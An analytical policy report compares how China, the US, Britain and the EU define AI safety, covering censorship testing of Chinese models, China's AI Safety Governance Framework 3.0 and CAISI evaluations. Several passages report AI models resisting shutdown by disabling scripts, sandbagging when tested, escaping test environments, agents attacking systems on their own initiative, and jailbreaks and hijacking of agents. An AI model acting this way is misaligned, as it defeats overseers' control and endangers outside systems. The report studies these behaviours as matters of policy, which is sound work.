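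The Chinese models also gave more false answers, though this difference is less clear. Between 8% and 22% of their responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Models also make false claims about people who rarely appear in their training data, so some of these errors may be unrelated to censorship.

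The refusals could come from regulation, the obvious explanation, or from Chinese models learning from more Chinese text, which censors have already shaped. To test the second explanation, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, as the standard's two refusal tests would encourage. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Interim Measures, refused least often.

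This evidence makes regulation the most likely main cause but does not prove it. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational, and that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its openness. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages may not describe current models.

Counting refusals also misses evasive answers. China Media Project asked three newer models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some and also praised official efforts.

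Censorship may also affect foreign models through Chinese text in their training data, an effect that China's filing rules cannot explain. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's control of information can influence American models, but found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

### Political triggers and insecure code

Political training may also make a model worse at unrelated work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks. The researchers added irrelevant phrases to the instructions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, making 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then rated the security of the code.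 It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the instructions had no added phrase, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western model in the same test. The share rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, DeepSeek worked out a detailed plan for the program before refusing.

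The Tibet result is less dramatic than CrowdStrike's headline increase of "up to 50%". Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, and the Tibet version produced about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with an expected 48. Among 121 versions, a few will look bad by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but doesn't say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons.

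CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association affected the code it writes. The company admits that it cannot establish the cause. If the suggestion is right, training for political security made the model's code less secure in the ordinary sense, and the standard's question banks would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

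### The rules on human-like chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies published rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, such as virtual friends and partners. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Tools for customer service, office work and study are exempt unless they involve such contact.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules. The list of banned content begins with threats to national security, subversion and separatism, and includes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. The same article forbids chatbots to encourage suicide, manipulate users into harmful decisions or make them emotionally dependent. The rules also require training data to conform to core socialist values.

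Many of the other duties would be uncontroversial in a democracy:

- Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services.
- Chatbots must make clear that they are not human, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

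A provider must assess the service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment focuses on matters such as training data, users in crisis, and the protection of children and the elderly. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) see a wider shift in the rules of spring 2026, from the content of answers towards the effects of AI on people's minds and relationships. But the new rules supplement the old ones, so a companion chatbot that falls under the Interim Measures must still meet their political requirements.

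The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations, or up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would cost a large company far more.

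## China's AI Safety Governance Framework: political security and loss of control in one document

TC260 dropped the passage on long-term dangers from its content standard, but it has given these dangers more attention each year in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework also covers forbidden content, so it shows how one Chinese body combines the two concerns. The committee published the third version on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) guided the work, and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, other institutes and companies helped to write it.

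Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. Ignoring it breaks no law, unlike launching a public chatbot without the content tests.

### Five principles

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with five principles, which in short are:

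- tolerate innovation, but act promptly on serious risks
- match measures to the level of risk, and keep updating them
- combine technical measures with good management, and make clear who is responsible for what
- cooperate with other countries
- ensure "trustworthy application" and prevent loss of control

Just above the list, the AI Safety Governance Framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority". It also calls preventing risk the starting point and goal of the whole effort, which leaves open what should happen when the two conflict.

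The first principle defines serious risks as those that threaten the public's legal rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. A leaked medical record, a banned article about Taiwan and a runaway AI system could all fit this definition, and the framework does not rank them.

The fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The wording comes almost unchanged from a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai two months earlier, quoted in Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The drafters evidently wanted Xi's authority behind the principle, but its wording requires no particular test or limit.

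### Where forbidden content and runaway AI appear

TC260 sorts risks into three classes. "Inherent" risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. "Application" risks arise when people use or misuse AI. "Derivative" risks are the wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and include the possibility of AI escaping human control.

The framework covers political content partly through the legal term "illegal information". Its inherent risks include unsuitable training data, which can distort a model's values and make it produce such information, and attackers who trick a model into producing it. In most countries the term would suggest fraud or child abuse images, but in China it also covers incitement against the socialist system and harm to the nation's image, because the Interim Measures of 2023 forbid both. A foreign reader could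 therefore miss that these passages concern politics. The politics were easier to recognise in Version 1.0, which named "ideological security" as something that AI-generated content could threaten.

Loss of control appears in all three of the framework's classes of risk. Under inherent risks, the framework warns that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after an order to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The framework names no companies, but the last example resembles an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in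 July 2026, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions.

The application class deals with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. An agent may misunderstand what its user wants, or an attacker may hijack its goal. The AI Safety Governance Framework also describes an agent with a legitimate task that decides by itself to attack a computer system because this would help complete the task. It treats this separately from hackers using AI, just as Western researchers distinguish loss of control from misuse.

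The framework's most far-reaching warning is in its preface, which says that AI already shows signs of improving itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of its development will exceed human foresight and control. Elsewhere, the framework calls for research towards agreed rules on "catastrophic risks".

The framework also covers rivalry between states, listing among the inherent risks countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It criticises closed models, the usual American kind, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. But it also criticises open models, the kind for which Chinese companies are best known, because users can remove the protections and developers cannot repair every copy.

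### From prediction to reported behaviour

The three versions differ most in how they describe loss of control.

| Version | Main changes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Covers inherent and application risks | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds derivative risks, principles for grading risks and principles for trustworthy AI | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
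| 3.0, September 2026 | Adds sections on agents and robots, and an appendix on managing agents | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, deceived testers and escaped from test environments |

SESEC is a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents the first version of the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal China made in 2023. Version 1.0's warning about self-aware machines sounded like science fiction and required nothing of companies in the near future. The Straits Times reports that after version 2.0 came out, an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the new principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". Testers can look for all of the behaviour in the 2026 box, because none of it depends on whether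 a machine is self-aware.

The Carnegie Endowment describes version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks, and version 3.0 should probably be read the same way. It is good evidence that experts close to the regulator follow foreign research on misbehaving models and accept much of it, but weaker evidence of what the Party leadership would give up to reduce the danger.

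### Grading and remedies

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists risk grading among the most significant changes of 2025. In version 3.0, the grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The same model would pose a small risk in a recipe app and a much larger risk as an agent with access to a power grid. The content standard, by contrast, sets the same pass marks for a simple chatbot and a very capable one. A powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory is harder to grade, because it would rate high on intelligence but low on scale of use.

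The remedies follow the three classes of risk, and their length gives a rough idea of the drafters' priorities. In the Chinese text, the technical remedies for application risks fill about three pages, those for inherent risks about two, and those for derivative risks about one. The appendix on agents is nine pages long. TC260 therefore treats loss of control mostly as a practical problem with products that companies already sell, and much less as a problem with future superhuman AI.

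According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government bodies write rules and standards and monitor risks. Companies must build safety into each stage from design to withdrawal, and have procedures for detecting, locating and handling problems. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, says companies' own assessments are to be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

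Some of these checks hardly exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told CCTV that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for how well models' guardrails work. The gap in guardrail testing matters most for loss of control. Such an admission is unusual in a broadcast promoting the framework, which makes it more believable.

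The government has gone a little further on agents. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that tell developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. But their purpose is to make agents safe enough for mass use. The agencies issued them to carry out the national plan for spreading AI and to promote the "innovative development" of agents, according to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics.

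### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 released version 3.0, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine. His ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency and also hunts for foreign spies at home. Chen lists six risks, which the finance site JRJ reprinted in *中国国家安全部部长* (2026).

| Risk, in Chen's order | Main examples | Where the danger comes from |
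|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated accounts | "Hostile forces" and people with bad intentions |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations |
| Spying and leaks | Automated data collection; sensitive material entered into foreign AI products | Foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users |
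| Unequal development | Export controls, closed models, monopolies over standards | Countries with a technological lead |
| Damage to social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility | Technology that develops faster than the law |
| Changes in warfare | AI in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel | Armed forces with better algorithms |

Chen writes that false or harmful material directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. Five of Chen's six headings are mainly about dangers from other people or countries. The other, the fifth, is mostly about the technology itself, and covers bias, privacy and who is to blame for an automated decision. None of the six covers AI escaping human control. Chen does mention "Lobster", an open-source agent tool that became popular in early 2026, but is worried that outsiders could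 use it to take over users' devices.

*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), an introduction to a French translation of the essay, contrasts this with the public alarm of American AI executives that month. It concludes that the Party worries mainly about what AI could do to its own control of politics. The essay supports that conclusion about Chen's ministry, but a minister in charge of catching spies can be expected to write about spies and hostile propaganda. Another part of the state published the framework a day later, and its priorities are different, so neither text is a reliable guide to the views of the Chinese state as a whole.

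Chen's remedies could serve several purposes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists stronger security reviews, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, research on Chinese chips and software, and faster work on AI laws. The platform could in principle detect both an agent that copies itself to other computers and a wave of political rumours. What it would be built to look for depends largely on who runs it.

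### Which bodies care about what

Several parts of the Chinese state have a say in AI policy, and their jobs pull them in different directions.

| Body | Main interest in AI | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Political security, foreign spying and cyberattacks | Investigations, public warnings |
| Cyberspace Administration, with TC260 | Content control; increasingly also agents and loss of control | Filing, standards, the framework |
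| Planning and industry ministries | Wider use of AI, with safety as a condition of growth | The "AI+" plan, industrial policy, technical guidance |
| Science ministry | Research and research ethics | Funding, ethics norms |
| Research laboratories | Technical progress and, for some scientists, loss of control | Research, advice, contacts abroad |

"AI+" is the State Council's 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, coordinates it. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, argues in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (CAICT, 2026) that the "flywheel" of development needs a "safety core" because growth cannot last without one. On this view, safety helps AI spread, and a measure that seriously slowed that spread would be hard to justify.

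The CAC used to be more clearly in charge. An expert interviewed by China Media Project in 2024 said the leadership had stopped seeing AI mainly as a matter of public opinion that it could leave to the CAC, and now saw it as a matter of national power. The expert pointed to that summer's Third Plenum, a meeting where the Party sets long-term policy. The plenum's decision put its call for a system to supervise AI safety in a passage on public safety rather than one on content.

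This change makes the framework more ambiguous as evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's technical expertise and the yearly updates to keep its influence. If so, the growing attention to loss of control may partly reflect a regulator's wish to stay relevant as the subject changes. The warnings could still be sincere, but the CAC's enthusiasm would be weak evidence of other agencies' views.

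The scientists most worried about extreme risks have less power. After the Bletchley summit, a group of them with good international contacts helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as designed to fit China's domestic politics. Carnegie adds that international contacts made AI safety a legitimate policy goal in China, though one ranked below economic growth. Geopolitechs expects the newer, China-led World AI Cooperation Organization to take over the association's role abroad.

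The scientists do not have a single, worked-out position either. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows several years of public comments by three leading figures. They recognise present and future dangers and call for action, but Logogram finds some of their views vague on details, as if nobody had argued hard against them.

### Does Beijing take loss of control seriously?

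The first framework has become harder to dismiss as diplomacy, even though TC260 published it in English as well as Chinese and linked it to a foreign policy initiative. Loss of control began as a paragraph about the distant future, then became a principle, and has since been covered by examples of real behaviour and guidelines for agents. Xi has called for human control and an emergency response system. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law, according to The Straits Times. The message also reaches readers at home. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (People's Daily, 2026), which appeared in the Party's main newspaper on 1 December, calls safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for high-quality growth.

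Chinese officials also have a practical reason for concern. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Earlier escapes of this kind involved American companies' models.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about what the government does. The "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These are high targets for systems that version 3.0 treats as a leading source of danger. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the plan's six areas, which include law enforcement, disaster response and city management as well as industry and consumer goods. Cowhig's translation of Chen's essay also shows how officials reconcile speed with caution, by treating innovation as the "primary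 driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement".

Chinese officials and state media have also shown little interest in slowing down. When Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, the Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic. A Chinese reader could well suspect a leading American company of wanting to stay ahead, so the newspaper could attack the call and still think the danger is real. Donald Trump also dismissed the warnings that month to protect America's lead over China. As Lawfare points out, both countries fear that slowing down would mean losing to the other.

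In *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, a People's Daily commentary that defends regulation, Gu Yekai (2026) explains Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Gu writes that AI has no consciousness of its own, and that whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how and for what purpose. Taken literally, this leaves out misalignment. But Gu also warns that a horse without reins may turn into a wild one beyond human control, and quotes Xi's demand for timely measures against this. These two explanations of the danger do not fit together well, but many officials may hold both.

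The Chinese state appears to take loss of control seriously as a problem for experts, regulators and product rules, but not as a reason to limit how fast AI develops or spreads. It controls political content much more strictly, with a launch procedure, thousands of test questions, pass marks and campaigns that remove products. For loss of control, it has a voluntary framework, guidelines for agents and, by an official's own account, unfinished tests. A rule that stops companies from releasing or using a very capable model until it has passed tests for deception and resistance to shutdown would be better evidence of commitment, and the planned AI law would be an obvious place for it.

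### Control by whom?

The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans are in control. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry used it in a set of ethics norms to mean control by individuals, who should be able to refuse an AI service, leave a conversation or stop a system at any time. The agent guidelines of 2026 likewise give the final decision to the user. But users can decide only within limits set by the state. If someone in Shanghai tells an agent to publish an essay in favour of Taiwan's independence, the agent must refuse.

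The AI Safety Governance Framework lists refusal of users' instructions among the signs that a model is departing from expected behaviour. Yet under China's content standard, a model should refuse some questions. These positions are consistent only if "expected" means expected by the developer and the regulator, whose wishes come before the user's.

Western companies also impose a hierarchy of control when they train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. In China, the Party is at the top of the hierarchy and uses it to protect its own rule. A government could therefore invoke "human control" to justify making every AI system obey its censors, and a foreign government that had agreed to the phrase would find it awkward to object.

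The Chinese Communist Party's interest in political control may help prevent loss of control over AI. A system that nobody can stop would not follow censors' instructions either, so the Party has its own reason to fear one. That reason does not apply to a system that the Party can control but its citizens cannot. Still, American and Chinese officials could both accept a test of whether a company's staff can interrupt an AI agent and revoke its access to other computers, without agreeing on whose orders the staff should follow.

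## How the United States, Britain and the European Union define AI safety

Western governments don't share one definition of AI safety either. The European Union has put its version into law, while Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes in 2025 and tied them more closely to national security. American officials have also begun to measure how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party claims. Some American and European rules limit what AI systems may say, so they can be used to test the argument that content control is part of safety everywhere.

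### The European Union's four risks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most advanced general-purpose models. To count as systemic, a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, but the developer can contest this.

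Almost any large harm could fit this definition. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with serious cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers

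Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research, but neither is on the final list of four.

The code's description of loss of control includes deception, self-replication and resistance to shutdown, much like the examples in China's 2026 framework. Of the code's risks, harmful manipulation comes closest to content control. It concerns methods and scale, such as a model that sends false, personalised messages to millions of voters, and doesn't treat any opinion as harmful in itself. But someone still has to decide when persuasion becomes harmful, and a Chinese official worried about AI-written rumours could accept much of the wording.

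### Britain's change of name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name suited the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

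According to UKTN (2025), a technology news site, the British institute lost its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected. China's standard for generative AI includes tests for discrimination and copyright infringement, so on these subjects the Chinese idea of AI safety is now broader than the British institute's.

Kyle played down the change, and Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* quotes a promise that the institute's work "won't change". Its work on loss of control mostly didn't. The AI Security Institute's research areas still include systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight and the use of AI to manipulate people. In March 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was studying whether models could evade human control and how likely they were to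 act on misaligned aims (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute also helps fund alignment research through a programme worth up to £27 million. The renaming seems to have changed how ministers justify the institute more than what its scientists do.

### The United States since 2023

President Joe Biden took a broad view of AI safety in his executive order of October 2023. The order listed "safe and secure" AI first among eight principles and called for standardised evaluations. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It singled out models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. It also covered discrimination, warning that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" (quoted by Brookings, a think tank).

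Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters (2026) took as a sign of a lighter approach to regulation. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration told CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on AI risk.

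On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI*, under which federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, notes that the order acknowledges technical limits and allows exceptions for national security systems.

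On paper, a model its developer trained to attack DEI would break the neutrality rule as clearly as one trained to promote it. But the order names DEI as its example of dogma, and all its examples of bias concern ideas the administration opposes. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump urging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, an appeal that goes well beyond federal purchasing.

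### The American review of new models

The administration returned to testing models before release after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

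Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the decision on Fable 5 as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the controls forced both models out of public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wide release in July. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate but concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, and the sequence of events supports that conclusion.

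Officials showed companies the finished framework in August but didn't publish it. It covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition, according to people who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It excludes open models, which anyone can download. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

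In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The court accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a danger to security.

The table compares what the main texts name as risks from advanced models.

| Risk | US order, 2023 | US order, June 2026 | British institute, current list | EU Code of Practice |
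|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, evasion through deception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | Only labels for AI-made content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | No, dropped in 2025 | Not among the four |

Under the June order, a model that deceived its testers but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Other American bodies take a broader view of AI safety. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, and a 2025 California law counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible catastrophe.

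### Scoring agreement with the Communist Party

American officials were testing Chinese models for political content before the Action Plan. Pakistan Today (2025) describes a government memo on tests of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. The Chinese models' answers were more likely than those of American models to support Beijing's territorial claims in the South China Sea, and DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen Square mentioned "stability and social harmony." Newer versions showed more signs of censorship.

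The Action Plan then ordered CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It dealt mostly with ability, cost and resistance to attack. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow an attacker's instructions.

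The political part consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI asked them in English and Chinese and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American models. Some of the underlying figures are less alarming than that ratio, such as DeepSeek V3.1's scores of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

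In November 2025 CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the Party's talking points on each question that a model's answer agrees with. If testers had linked five talking points to a question about Taiwan and the answer agreed with one, it would score 20%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that these scores are not directly comparable with the September ones.

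CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but the score counts how often a model agrees with Party narratives. A model that refused to discuss Tiananmen would repeat no talking points, so it might appear less censored than one that gave a partly official answer. Pan and Xu count refusals, which this score could miss. The American government also decides which claims count as Party narratives, and CAISI published no matching score for claims that favour Washington. The results can therefore show that Chinese models lean towards Beijing, but not that American models are neutral.

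Other researchers confirm the lean but disagree about whether it varies by language. CEIAS, a Central European research institute, found that Kimi switched to Party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, even when the question concerned another country. The effect was stronger in languages other than English. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts and found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. One possible reason for the difference is that a company can add filters to its own chatbot that are missing when someone else runs the model.

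CAISI's next reports had no political score. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered five technical fields and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. In July, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. CAISI doesn't explain why it left out the political score, but the focus on hacking fits Washington's growing concern with cyberattacks after Mythos.

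CAISI also has an interest in the results, because its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But the centre has also published findings that help America's rivals, such as that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese authorities have their own objections to foreign models, and recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's because of flaws that they said allow American surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press.

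### Do democracies have their own content control?

CAISI's questions resemble those in the Chinese question banks, but the scoring is reversed, so an answer that helps a model pass in China may give it a worse result in Washington. A Chinese company needs acceptable answers before it can launch a model, whereas CAISI has set no pass mark and a bad result doesn't bar anyone from using the model. The "woke AI" order and European law are closer equivalents to China's rules.

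| | US order on federal purchases | EU ban on manipulative AI | EU rules on illegal online content | China's rules on generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Online platforms and other hosts | Providers of services to the public in mainland China |
| What the rule covers | Ideological judgements that developers build in | Deceptive or manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Whatever EU or national law already forbids | 31 risks, including subversion and harm to the national image |
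| Main penalty | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, if higher | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No launch, fines or closure |
| Right of appeal | Contract appeals boards and federal courts | Courts | Complaint to the platform, an outside dispute body, courts | Official review or a lawsuit, in courts under Party leadership |
| Whose interest it mainly protects | The government as a buyer, and its idea of neutrality | People whom AI might deceive | Depends on the law: children, consumers, victims of crime | The Party, and also users, children and businesses |

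Those who see the American and Chinese systems as alike can point out that Trump's order lets politicians decide what neutrality means. A developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for the government. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* compares the American plans for testing before release with China's 2023 Interim Measures. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that such reviews will grow, and that officials who now ask for safeguards against cyber weapons could later ask a company why its model disagrees with federal policy. The left-leaning Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine officials making secret demands about content as a condition of release.

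European governments also restrict political speech. In 2022 the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, citing propaganda and threats to its public order and security. In 2021 Germany extended a criminal law that gives politicians special protection against defamation to cover insults too. The German law is better evidence of a similarity to speech controls that protect a regime, because it can shield people in power from their critics.

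These examples are much narrower than China's rules. The American order applies to government purchases and calls for the government to be "hesitant" about regulating what models do in the private market. Under the order, a company that sells the public a chatbot that mocks Trump can lose at most its federal business. The EU's manipulation ban applies only to cases involving deceptive methods and serious harm, so a chatbot that openly argues against the European Commission would not break it. RT's French branch was able to challenge the broadcasting ban before the EU's General Court, although it lost. A German politician who brings a complaint over an insult has to convince a court, and opponents can campaign to repeal the law or vote the politician out.

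European law also leaves much propaganda unregulated. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence, found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove the political guidance in them. Its *Guided Intelligence* concludes that, under the current AI Act, Europeans could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives through systems built on these models. This gap suggests that the Act was not designed to keep out hostile opinions.

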